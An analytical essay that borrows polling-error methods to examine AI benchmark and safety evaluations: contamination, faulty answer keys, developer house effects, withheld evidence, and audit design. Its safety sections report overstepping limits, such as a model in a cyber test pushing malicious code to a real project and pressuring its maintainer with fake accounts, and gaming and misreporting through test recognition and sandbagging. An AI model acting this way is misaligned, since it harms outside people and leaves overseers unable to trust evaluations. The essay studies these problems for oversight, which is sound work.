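Han and colleagues tested how an industry-wide polling failure would affect *The Economist*'s model. Using the polls available two weeks before the 2016 presidential election, they changed only the expected shared bias, from zero to about 1 point of vote share. This moved a substantial number of electoral votes in the forecast. A forecast giving the Democrats a chance of 80% or more could therefore depend heavily on the assumption of no shared bias, which the polls can't confirm. Although the simulated bias was the same in every state, the forecast moved less in states where economic and political conditions favoured the Democrats.

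### The 2026 midterms

The November 2026 midterm elections provided a real example of shared error. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, found that the Democrats' margin was 3.5 points better than their polling averages, compared with a typical miss of 2.8 points since 1998. Democrats did better than the polls in 18 of 22 Senate races. If the polls in each race had been equally likely to miss in either direction, independently of the other races, at least 18 would miss in the same direction only about once in 230 elections.

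Polls of the national House vote had Democrats ahead by about 9 points, and Morris projected a win of about 14. *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* (Rothschild, 2026) used an earlier projection of 13 and called the miss larger than the one in 2016. Morris ranks it as smaller than the 2016 miss because he averages over all kinds of races.

In six close Senate races, polling firms' average errors ranged from 2.1 points for the *New York Times* and Siena to 7.2 for Emerson (Stevenson, 2026, *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*). The ranking is rough because Emerson polled only four of the six races. Although the firms' errors differed in size, every miss of more than 5 points understated the Democrats.

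Both proposed explanations involve methods that many firms share. Rothschild suggests that pollsters may have overcorrected for earlier misses by weighting their samples to match the 2024 vote. Morris blames the models that pollsters use to decide who is likely to vote. In his own polls, people who said they would definitely vote had favoured Harris in 2024 by 5.2 points, almost the same margin as among people who did vote, so the samples looked sound. He acknowledges that this check would miss some biases, such as Trump voters who had switched sides being less willing to answer polls.

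Undecided voters can also cause a shared error. *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations* (Bon, Ballard and Baffour, 2017) found that 5.1% of voters were undecided in the last week of the 2016 campaign, up from 3.5% in 2012. Many forecasters split them evenly between the candidates. If two thirds had chosen the same candidate, the even split alone would have put the lead off by 1.7 points.

Past results would not have helped predict the direction of the 2026 miss. By 2022, the correction that Branstetter and colleagues tested was moving polls towards the Republicans, and a similar correction in 2026 would have made the error larger.

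### Test questions in training data

AI models learn from huge collections of text, which may include the questions and answers of public benchmarks. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found signs of this in models from three companies. OpenAI had GPT-5 question each model about every task over 15 rounds, varying its approach to draw out memorized details. GPT-5 had the correct solutions and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks.

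This shows that the models remembered some tasks, but not how much this raised their scores. As a rough guide, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, often because their marking required something the task description didn't mention. Those tasks make up 6.2% of the test, and the best published score had risen by 6.0 points in the previous six months. Memory could therefore account for as much as half a year of apparent progress.

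The real effect may be smaller. OpenAI describes only one of the 31 cases in detail. In that case, GPT-5.2 recalled a parameter name from the release notes of Django, a popular web framework, and knowing a framework's release notes is partly a legitimate skill. Some of the other solutions may have been good guesses.

### Wrong answer keys

Faulty marking usually lowers scores. On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, after finding errors in 42% of them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it corrected 123 problems in the three easier tiers and removed 5. In Tier 4, the hardest, 19 of the original 50 problems had errors, of which it corrected 12 and removed 7.

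Digital Applied (2026), an agency's blog, reports that all scores rose on the new version while the ranking of models stayed similar. It infers that the old version had marked correct answers as wrong. That is plausible, but removing problems could also raise scores. If no model could get credit for the seven problems that Epoch AI removed from Tier 4, a model that solved 20 would go from 20/50 (40%) to 20/43 (46.5%) without any corrections.

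Epoch AI had estimated that 5 to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were faulty. OpenAI's audit found faults in about 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the benchmark. In 35.5% of the tasks OpenAI checked, the grading required implementation details that a correct solution need not have. In another 18.8%, the grading checked for features that the task description didn't mention.

Wrong answer keys lower the scores of better models more, because those models have more correct answers marked wrong. If a fifth of the keys are wrong, a model that truly solves 20% of the problems scores about 16%, and one that solves 90% scores about 72%. The ranking stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 70 points to 56.

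### Training for the format, and recognising the test

A model can get better at a type of test without getting better at the underlying subject. FrontierMath, for example, requires each answer to be a Python function with no inputs, and forces the model to submit an answer once it has used 660,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). Practice with these rules could raise a model's score even if it got no better at mathematics.

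This kind of gain can be large. Singh and colleagues doubled a small model's win rate on a similar test by training it on Chatbot Arena prompts. That was a deliberate experiment, so it doesn't show how much developers' training inflates the scores they publish.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In the Django case, GPT-5.2 decided to add the parameter and wrote in its reasoning, "Hidden tests will check new behavior." A programmer fixing the same fault at work would have no hidden tests to satisfy. One transcript is not enough to estimate how often this happens or how many points it adds. Recognising a test could also lower a model's score if the model held back, which is a more serious concern in safety tests.

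### Why independent reruns miss these errors

An independent tester who runs the same questions will reproduce most of these errors. Epoch AI marks SWE-bench Verified with the original projects' own tests, so it rejects the same correct solutions as other testers do. A model that remembers a task will do so whoever runs the evaluation. Epoch AI's prompt also tells the model not to modify the tests, which may make it easier for the model to recognise that it is being evaluated. The two scores in a matched pair could therefore agree perfectly and both be 6 points too high.

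| Shared error | Usual effect on scores | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in training data | Too high | New questions of known difficulty |
| Training for the format | Too high | The same skills in another format |
| Wrong answer keys | Too low | Experts checking the key |
| Recognising the test | Either | Tasks that resemble ordinary use |

A common capability scale doesn't solve the problem either. If shared errors give every model an equal gain, the benchmark only looks easier, and comparisons between models remain sound. But shared errors can grow over time, because newer models have more chances to learn from old tests, and that growth will then appear as progress on the scale. If the shared inflation of scores grew by 2.5 percentage points a year at GPT-5's level, it would account for nearly a fifth of the yearly progress on Ho and colleagues' scale.

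### How past elections help

Forecasters can use past election results to estimate how large a shared error to expect, but not its direction. If misses follow a normal distribution, an average size of 2.8 points implies a standard deviation of about 3.5. The 2026 miss was that large, and forecasters should expect one at least as big in about one election out of three. The Democrats' strong result would have been unsurprising under a forecast that allowed for this.

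Results from several elections also allow forecasters to separate shared errors from house effects. *Bayesian forecasting of electoral outcomes with new parties' competition* (2016) divides the error of each poll into four parts:

error = pollster's bias + election effect + trend + noise

A pollster's bias carries over from one election to the next, while the election effect shifts all pollsters equally in a given election. With only one election and no result, we could only guess at both.

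*Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) calculates how uncertain polls would be without such experience. Its example is a *New York Times*/Siena poll from the summer of 2024, in which about 1.4% of the voters called took part. The pollsters reported a margin of sampling error of 2.8 points. If we assume nothing about the other 98.6%, the paper's formula gives a total margin of error of about 49 points, and interviewing more people at the same response rate would hardly reduce it.

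Polls are far more accurate than that in practice, which we know from checking them against hundreds of elections. AI aggregators need some other outcome to check their estimates against. Several outcomes could each help calibrate a different part of the error.

### Freshly written private tests

New questions that no model has seen can measure how much memorisation raises scores. But a lower score on the new questions may just mean they are harder. A model that predates both sets of questions can serve as a control.

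Suppose the older model scores 40% on the public set and 35% on the new one, which makes the new set 0.21 logits harder. A recent model that scores 80% on the public set should score about 76% on the new one. If it scores 68%, its public score is probably about 8 points too high. With 200 questions in each set, a difference that large could still be due to chance, so the comparison would need several recent models.

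Keeping a test private doesn't prevent mistakes in its answer key. Epoch AI had kept nearly all of FrontierMath private, and 42% of the problems still had errors. Private tests may also be harder to check, because fewer outsiders can examine them. Some developers also have more access than others. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. If that access helped OpenAI's models, it would also raise their scores on those problems in Epoch AI's own runs.

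OpenAI now recommends privately written tests and cites GDPval, in which professionals write tasks from their own fields and trained reviewers grade the results. Human graders can accept a correct solution that an automatic test would reject. But this method is expensive and requires a new set of tasks whenever the old one leaks.

### Task time horizons

A model's *time horizon* is how long people take to do the tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues checked their capability scale against time horizons collected by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the models, then used it to predict the time horizons of the rest.

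The predictions had an R² of 0.85, so they accounted for 85% of the variation. For the 18 single benchmarks with enough data, the median R² was 0.62. GPQA Diamond reached 0.75 and FrontierMath 0.97, but FrontierMath shared only about ten models with METR's data. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², so its predictions were worse than guessing the average for every model. Combining benchmarks therefore seems to cancel some of their individual faults.

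This is good evidence that the scale measures something real, but it can't rule out a shared error. The straight line is fitted to the data, so if every model's estimated capability were 0.2 units too high, the line would shift by 0.2 units and R² would still be 0.85. R² would also be unchanged if the excess grew in proportion to capability.

An R² this high is also easier to reach when both quantities have risen over time. A harder test would be predicting which of several models released in the same few months has the longest time horizon.

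Time horizons come from tests too, so they may share some of the same faults. They are most useful for detecting a bias that affects one model or one group of models. They also show how much a small bias would matter, since an excess of 0.2 units doubles the predicted time horizon on Ho and colleagues' line.

### Results in real work

An aggregator could also check its estimates against how much useful work people get done with each model. This is the closest equivalent to an election result, because people care about it directly. A model can't have memorised the answer to a problem that arose at a company this morning, and there is no test for it to recognise.

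Results at work also depend on the users, their tools and the tasks they choose to delegate, so a company that gives the best model to its best engineers would overestimate what the model adds. Assigning models to tasks at random would avoid this. For example, a software company could randomly choose which of two models attempts each bug fix, then compare how many of each model's fixes its engineers accept and keep.

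Detecting small differences would require large trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the acceptance rate from 50% to 55%, the company would need about 1,600 tasks for each model. By the time it had collected them, a newer model might have replaced both.

Such trials could help calibrate index points against useful output. Suppose earlier pairs of models that were 5 points apart on an index differed by 10 percentage points in acceptance rate. If the newest pair with the same index gap differed by only 2, the index would probably be overstating recent progress. But a software trial would do little to calibrate scores for medicine or mathematics, and acceptance rates contain some error because engineers can accept bad repairs.

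### Forecasts of scores on new benchmarks

The easiest option is to predict scores before anyone publishes them. For a completely new benchmark, an aggregator first needs scores from at least a few models to estimate the benchmark's difficulty and slope. It can then predict the other models' scores.

Ho and colleagues think their scale overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models score near zero on them and such scores contain little information. The scale accounts for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. The researchers had used these same benchmarks to fit the scale, so real forecasts would probably be less accurate.

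Correct forecasts also wouldn't prove that the scores are right. If developers train all their models for the same kind of question, a new benchmark with such questions will inflate their scores, and an aggregator that predicts those scores perfectly will have the same bias. Silver Bulletin has this problem when it tunes its curve to predict the next polls instead of the vote.

When an aggregator adjusts a developer's score for house effects, it is in effect predicting what an independent tester would find. A later independent run can fairly test that prediction. New independent scores could therefore calibrate corrections for house effects well, even though they can't calibrate corrections for shared error.

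### Scoring an AI aggregator

A scoring rule turns forecasts and outcomes into a measure of accuracy. It should reward an aggregator for stating its uncertainty honestly, which requires a range for each prediction and not just a single number. The logarithmic score does this. For a forecast with mean *m* and standard deviation *d*, and an outcome *y*, it is (leaving out a constant):

score = −ln *d* − (*y* − *m*)²/(2*d*²)

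Higher scores are better. The first term penalises vague forecasts, and the second penalises misses, especially by confident forecasters. Suppose two aggregators both predict 80%, one with a standard deviation of 2 points and the other with 5:

| Actual score | Forecast of 80 ± 2 | Forecast of 80 ± 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | −0.8 | −1.6 |
| 88% | −8.7 | −2.9 |

The confident forecaster gains 0.8 when the result is close to the forecast and loses 5.8 when it is not, so overstating precision doesn't help in the long run.

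The aggregator would have to publish its forecasts before the results come out. An independent party should choose the tests and publish every result, because developers could otherwise withhold poor results, which would make the aggregator look more or less accurate than it is.

The correction's score also needs two simple baselines for comparison. One takes every developer's number at face value, and the other subtracts the same amount from all developers' scores. If separate house effects for each developer can't beat the second baseline, they are probably fitting noise.

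Scoring each benchmark separately would hide overconfidence that comes from ignoring shared error. Suppose forecasts for 20 benchmarks have independent errors with a standard deviation of 4 points and a shared error with a standard deviation of 3. Each forecast is then off by about 5 points, and an aggregator that reports this uncertainty will score well on every benchmark. But if it wrongly treats the errors as independent, it will estimate that its average over all 20 is off by about 1.1 points, when the true figure is 3.1. The scoring rule should therefore score the average as well. An aggregator that ignored shared error would get an expected score of about −4.0 on the average, and one that allowed for it would get −1.6.

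## Whether the correction works for safety evaluations

AI developers publish three main kinds of safety results alongside capability scores. *Dangerous-capability tests* measure whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. *Behaviour rates* measure how often a model does something unwanted, such as deceiving its user or stating falsehoods as fact. *Risk judgments* are written conclusions about how likely a model is to cause serious harm. Anyone correcting for house effects has to assume, before seeing any data, which way the developer's interest pushes a result, and this is clearer for some of these results than for others.

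### The direction of the bias

A low score on a dangerous-capability test is reassuring, but it is easy to get one by accident through a weak harness, low reasoning effort or a short time limit. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on writing software exploits, for instance, roughly doubled when the model hit fewer limits. A developer that wants to show its model is safe to release has little reason to look for a setup that would raise the score.

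But the same developer may also want a high score. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra included results on exploits and reverse engineering, presumably because customers who defend computer systems need those skills. So the bias could raise or lower the reported score, depending on why the developer published it.

Developers' incentives are simpler for behaviour rates, because a low rate of deception or hallucination looks good to both customers and regulators. Their incentives are also fairly clear for risk judgments, since a company that has decided to release a model wants to conclude that the risk is low.

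| Safety result | Direction of the developer's interest | Can a correction use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Down for reassurance, up for marketing | Only if the motive is clear |
| Rate of bad behaviour | Down | Yes |
| Judgment of overall risk | Down | There is no score to adjust |

Suppose a developer reports 50% on a dangerous-capability test, with a standard error of 3 points, and such scores are typically off by about 6 points. If we know the score is too low, by 6 points give or take 3, the best estimate is 56%, with a standard deviation of √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points. If the score is equally likely to be 6 points too high or 6 too low, the best estimate stays at 50%, and the standard deviation rises to √(3² + 6²) ≈ 6.7 points.

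For behaviour rates, we could use the prior that forecasters apply to partisan polls, which assumes the direction of the bias in advance. The correction works better as a ratio than as a number of percentage points, because the rates are often small. If independent testers usually found 1.5 times the developer's rate, we would correct Astra's reported hallucination rate from 4.2% to 6.3%. The 1.5 is invented, and estimating the real ratio would require matched pairs of developer and independent results.

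The prior should still give some probability to the opposite error. Developers sometimes test with deliberately difficult prompts, which could make their rates higher than those ordinary users would experience.

Risk judgments are harder to correct because they are arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers several threats, including misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The report supports its conclusion on misalignment with eight claims. The first is that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", and others use phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

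A small bias in each step of such an argument can compound into a large one. Suppose harm requires three things to happen, with true probabilities of 10%, 20% and 20%. The overall risk is 0.4%. If the developer estimates each probability at half its true value, which looks like a modest difference of opinion at any single step, the result is 0.05%, one eighth of the true risk.

### How much safety data developers share

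Independent data appear to be more plentiful for safety than for capability. In the public results that Reuel and colleagues compiled for *Evaluation Cards*, the developer was the only source for 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% for agentic benchmarks and 12.5% for general ones.

However, those figures cover published benchmarks, which may not be the tests that companies rely on. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who develop safety benchmarks. Those in industry said their own safety evaluations used internal tests, attempts to provoke failures, user logs and user feedback, but no published benchmarks. Five interviews can't establish how common this is. But if this is typical, there are no matched pairs to draw on, because developers seldom run the tests that outsiders have plenty of results on, and outsiders can't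 run the developers' internal tests.

Developers and outside evaluators seem to divide the work of evaluating social impacts in a similar way. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found that developers' own reporting was sparse, while outside evaluators covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly.

Developers' safety documents also differ in emphasis. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, compared the documentation of five leading models. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety evaluations, including tests of deception, biological risk and cybersecurity. Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4.5 covered both the model's attempts to cheat on its training tasks and studies of its internal workings. xAI's documentation for Grok 4.1 concentrated on refusals, resistance to manipulation and dual-use risks, while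 Meta's for Llama 4 gave more space to safeguards and environmental impact.

Two documents can cover the same topic with different tests. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported results on BBQ, a public test of social bias, but nobody seems to have counted how many other named safety tests two or more developers report.

Mamirov and colleagues also scored the documentation of 50 models for completeness. Leading developers such as xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic got about 80%, and most others got less than 60%. The documents lost the most points on deception (148 out of 200), hallucination (124 out of 200) and child safety (116 out of 200). These scores are approximate, because three language models assigned them by majority vote from web search results. They also measure how much a company discloses, so a company could score 100% using only tests that nobody else runs.

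The most useful common data may come from outsiders who test several companies' models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. Like a pollster covering four races, a tester working at four companies would bring any bias of its own to all of them, so the bias would largely cancel in comparisons between them.

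### Tests that only one developer runs

Suppose company A's model deceives users in 3% of cases on A's private test, and company B's model does so in 6% of cases on B's. B's model may be more deceptive, or B's test may be better at provoking deception. Putting the results on a common scale can't show which, because estimating a test's difficulty requires models that have also taken other tests of the same thing. If only A's models take A's test, a statistical model can fit any result by changing the test's difficulty, and it can't estimate A's house effect either.

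A single link between the two tests would help a great deal. If an outside tester ran B's model on A's test and also found a rate of 3%, the two models would look equally deceptive and B's test would look harder. The link would need about 750 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of telling a 3% rate from a 6% rate.

Even then, the companies might not agree on what counts as deception. Li and colleagues cite a review of 210 safety benchmarks, 94% of which disclosed uncertainty about the correct labels. An interviewee who worked on mental health told them that even psychiatrists struggled to agree on which answers were harmful. A gap between two testers' rates may therefore reflect different definitions. Capability tests with clear answers mostly avoid this kind of setup effect.

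An unchanged private test can still show whether a developer's newer models do better than its older ones, which is sometimes the comparison that matters for safety. In November 2026, METR assessed whether Anthropic's progress was accelerating, partly by using the company's own version of the Epoch index. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

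When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. This leaves it unclear whether the gap reflects a measurement problem or a real difference between models, and the same ambiguity makes house effects hard to separate from specialisation. It matters for safety because a company whose progress suddenly speeds up has less time to prepare safeguards.

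### METR's access to unpublished evidence

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk documents with access to nonpublic material. These reviews show how selective disclosure can affect written evidence.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could veto or redact their review, but it made no redactions, and they kept all their conclusions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they credited this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

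Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version might have reached the same verdict but trusted the monitoring too much. That excess trust would matter more with each new model, because limited ability stops providing protection as models improve.

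The second case concerns how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that its overall speed-up might plausibly exceed 2. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

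In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public sentence about the threshold was defensible as a best guess, but it omitted the uncertainty that made this a close call.

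In the third case, the public can't see most of the key evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though Bot Mutiny notes that METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guessed that most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%, came from AI.

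Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was able to list the kinds of evidence involved, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR reached a conclusion.

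Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions is plausible, but evidence withheld for that reason is still missing not at random. The better a company's methods for speeding up research, the more its rivals could learn from them, and the more it has to redact. The amount missing therefore depends on the research speedup METR was trying to measure, even if Anthropic had no wish to mislead anyone.

Statistical corrections for missing scores can't replace a withheld account of how a monitoring system failed, because such an account has no score to estimate. Readers can only decide how much to trust someone who has seen it.

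That trust also has limits. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, but it received free use of the company's models and acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses private information.

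These cases also don't measure Anthropic's honesty relative to its rivals. They exist because Anthropic gave METR access, and a company that refused would leave no such record. Outside review has led to changes in the public documents. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that an earlier report, from February 2026, did not adequately support its conclusion. METR (2026) then published an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along similar lines. The August report also includes some embarrassing disclosures. Those listed in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* include direct training on misaligned behaviour and a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

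### Models that recognise a test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The 21% rate (95% interval about 11% to 35%) applies only to this scenario.

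The institute's follow-up in October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, found that newer Claude models attacked less often and more often wrote that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models recognizing the test.

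A simple formula shows why the distinction matters. If a model recognises the test in a share *q* of runs, then:

measured failure rate = *q* × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − *q*) × (rate when it does not)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the runs where it recognises the test and 20% of its other runs. If it recognises 60% of runs as tests, the measured rate is 9.2%. If an otherwise identical successor recognises 90%, the measured rate falls to 3.8%. The successor looks more than twice as safe, but in ordinary use, where there is no test to recognise, both would misbehave 20% of the time.

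Researchers could leave out the runs in which the model said it was being tested, but this works only if the model always says so when it recognises a test. If the successor mentioned the test in only two thirds of the runs where it recognised one, the remaining runs would still include some in which it knew it was being tested, and their failure rate would be 6.5% instead of 20%. Anthropic's August report lists among its limitations that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe".

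A model that recognizes a dangerous-capability test might deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call *sandbagging*. The low score would then look like a lack of ability.

The bias can also go the other way, especially in cybersecurity. A model that believes it is in a simulation may attack more freely, because attacking is its assigned task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

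That explanation fits the AISI incident less well. When the institute replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person, the attack rate did not fall. The model might not have believed the message, but when asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful.

The direction of this bias therefore depends on the test and, like other shared errors, it would not show up in matched pairs.

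### What zero failures can prove

Some failures are so rare and severe that a typical test will probably never show one. A clean result then gives an upper limit on how often the failure happens. If each of *n* independent trials has the same probability *p* of failure, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

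*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | 6.7% | 67,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

A thousand trials without a failure are reassuring about a chatbot's politeness, but they provide little evidence about a failure that would be disastrous even if it happened once in a million uses.

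The limit also assumes that testers notice every failure. If they catch only half, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. Anthropic, for example, missed an incident when it first searched for cybersecurity incidents. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but left out a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic found this set, which contained a fourth incident, while preparing material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, of which an initial filter flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

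The smaller search found three incidents in 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000, while the larger found four in 481 million, or one in 120 million. The lower rate is not evidence of greater safety, because the larger search included many transcripts in which an incident was unlikely or impossible. The trials were also not independent, since all four incidents came from one configuration error in evaluations built by the same outside partner. Without that error, hundreds of millions of clean transcripts would have provided little evidence about what Claude does when a "simulation" turns out to be real.

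### Where averages mislead

These limits support the common objection that aggregating safety results hides rare disasters. Suppose a model fails half the time in one of 1,000 scenarios and never fails in the others. Its average failure rate is 0.05%, but anyone who finds the weak scenario can make it fail in about half their attempts.

Averages can also give too much weight to minor failures. A failure that happens once in 100 uses and costs $10 has an expected cost of 10 cents per use. One that happens once in 10,000 uses and costs $10 million has an expected cost of $1,000 per use. The average of the two failure rates would depend almost entirely on the first.

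But the objection applies to averaging percentages, and adding up the trials works better. If five testers each run 1,000 trials without a failure, averaging their results gives 0%, which is no more informative than one tester's result. Together they have run 5,000 trials without a failure, which lowers the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.3% to 0.06%. This only works if the trials differ from one another. If all five testers used the same 1,000 prompts, the extra runs would mostly show that the model answers those prompts consistently.

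Results from similar models can help too. Suppose earlier models failed about once in 500 trials, and we give those results the same weight as 500 trials of the new model. If the new model has no failures in 1,000 trials, its estimated failure rate is 1/(500 + 1,000), or about 0.07%, and the upper limit is 0.2%. This is shrinkage again, and it gives a more believable estimate than zero. But it assumes that the new model resembles the old ones. Anthropic warns in its report that this may not hold, because a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

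### The case for an uncertain estimate

Refusing to correct a behaviour rate usually means that people will use the developer's figure, which amounts to estimating that its bias is exactly zero.

Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to have staff check a model's answers. Checking costs $1 per answer, and an unchecked false answer costs $20 on average, so checking saves money if more than 5% of answers are false. The developer reports 4%, and the hospital would not check the answers based on that figure alone. A correction based on other developers' matched pairs gives 6%, with a range of 3% to 12%. That range is wide, but if the hospital has nothing better, it should check the answers.

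The same reasoning is weaker for dangerous capabilities, where it is unclear even whether scores should be adjusted up or down. An aggregator could still show scores under several labelled setups and highlight the highest, since someone with bad intentions will use whichever setup works best. The highest score will include some luck, but slightly overstating a dangerous capability is often less harmful than missing it.

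A combined safety score would be more likely to do harm. One of Li and colleagues' interviewees worried that safety benchmarks give developers "a false sense" of safety, and another thought that companies often publicise them as part of a PR campaign. A single number that averaged hallucination, sabotage and help with weapons would be well suited to PR, because a model's score could improve if it made fewer factual errors, even as it became more dangerous. Separate estimates for each behaviour, with the number of trials and the upper limit beside any rate of zero, would be harder to misuse.

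## Audits and disclosure rules that would supply the missing data

Corrections for house effects and selective reporting are uncertain mainly because they rely on scores that developers and testers chose to publish. Audits could supply the missing scores, and disclosure rules could make published scores easier to compare. Pollsters and drug companies already work under similar rules, with mixed results.

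### What each remedy would measure

| Remedy | What it would help to estimate | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent reruns | House effects | Results the developer never published |
| A list of tests fixed in advance | How many results are missing | Errors in the published scores |
| Audits of randomly chosen tests | The average of the missing results | Errors the auditor shares with the developer |
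| Disclosure of harness, effort and attempts | Setup effects | Anything the developer leaves out |

Reruns are most informative if the auditor runs each test twice, once with the developer's setup and once with a standard one. Suppose a developer reports 80%, and the auditor gets 78% with the developer's setup and 70% with the standard one. The difference in setup then accounts for 8 of the 10 points between the reported score and the standard-setup score. The other 2 could come from luck, a favourable choice of run or a mistake.

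A list fixed in advance shows which results are missing. In the earlier example, a company ran 40 tests and published 30 scores averaging 80%, so the average over all 40 could be anywhere from 60% to 85%. Suppose the company had registered the 40 tests, and an auditor picks 5 of the 10 missing ones at random, runs them with the company's setup and gets an average of 70%. The best estimate for all 40 tests is:

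(30 × 80 + 10 × 70)/40 = 77.5%

If the missing scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, this estimate has a standard error of about 0.6 points. Five reruns would therefore narrow the range from 25 points to about 2.5.

Selecting tests at random also provides an instrument for Heckman's correction, so a statistician could extend the correction to tests no auditor has run. The tests have to be selected after the developer finishes the model, since otherwise the developer could train it for them.

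### How many tests an audit needs

SPAR's results suggest that the gap between developers' and independent scores varies with a standard deviation of about 11 points. If the gaps are independent, the number of matched pairs needed to measure one developer's average gap is:

pairs = (11/standard error)²

Reducing the standard error to 2 points takes about 30 pairs, and reducing it to 1 point takes about 120. With 30 pairs, the 95% interval would be about 8 points wide, which is narrow enough to distinguish an honest developer from one that inflates its scores by 5 points, but not from one that inflates them by 2.

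Thirty pairs are also hard to get. Epoch AI runs 13 of its index's benchmarks itself, so it would need at least three models from a developer that had reported scores on most of those benchmarks. It would need at least ten models for 120 pairs, and the developer's house effect might have changed by the time that many were released.

Pairs from the same model are probably related, which makes them less informative. If the 30 pairs came from ten tests on each of three models, and gaps for the same model had a correlation of 0.2, the standard error would be 3.4 points instead of 2.

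Repeating each test many times would help little. Chance accounts for less than 4 of the 11 points on a test the size of GPQA Diamond, so even removing it would only reduce the number of pairs from 30 to about 26. An auditor with a fixed budget should usually run more tests once each rather than repeat fewer tests.

If developers disclosed their exact setups, auditors would need far fewer pairs of developer and auditor scores. Suppose an auditor could copy the developer's setup exactly, and the gaps between paired scores then had a standard deviation of only 4 points. The average gap would have a standard error of 2 points with 4 pairs and 1 point with 16. These pairs would no longer measure how much the developer gained by choosing a favourable setup, but a few extra runs with a standard setup could show that.

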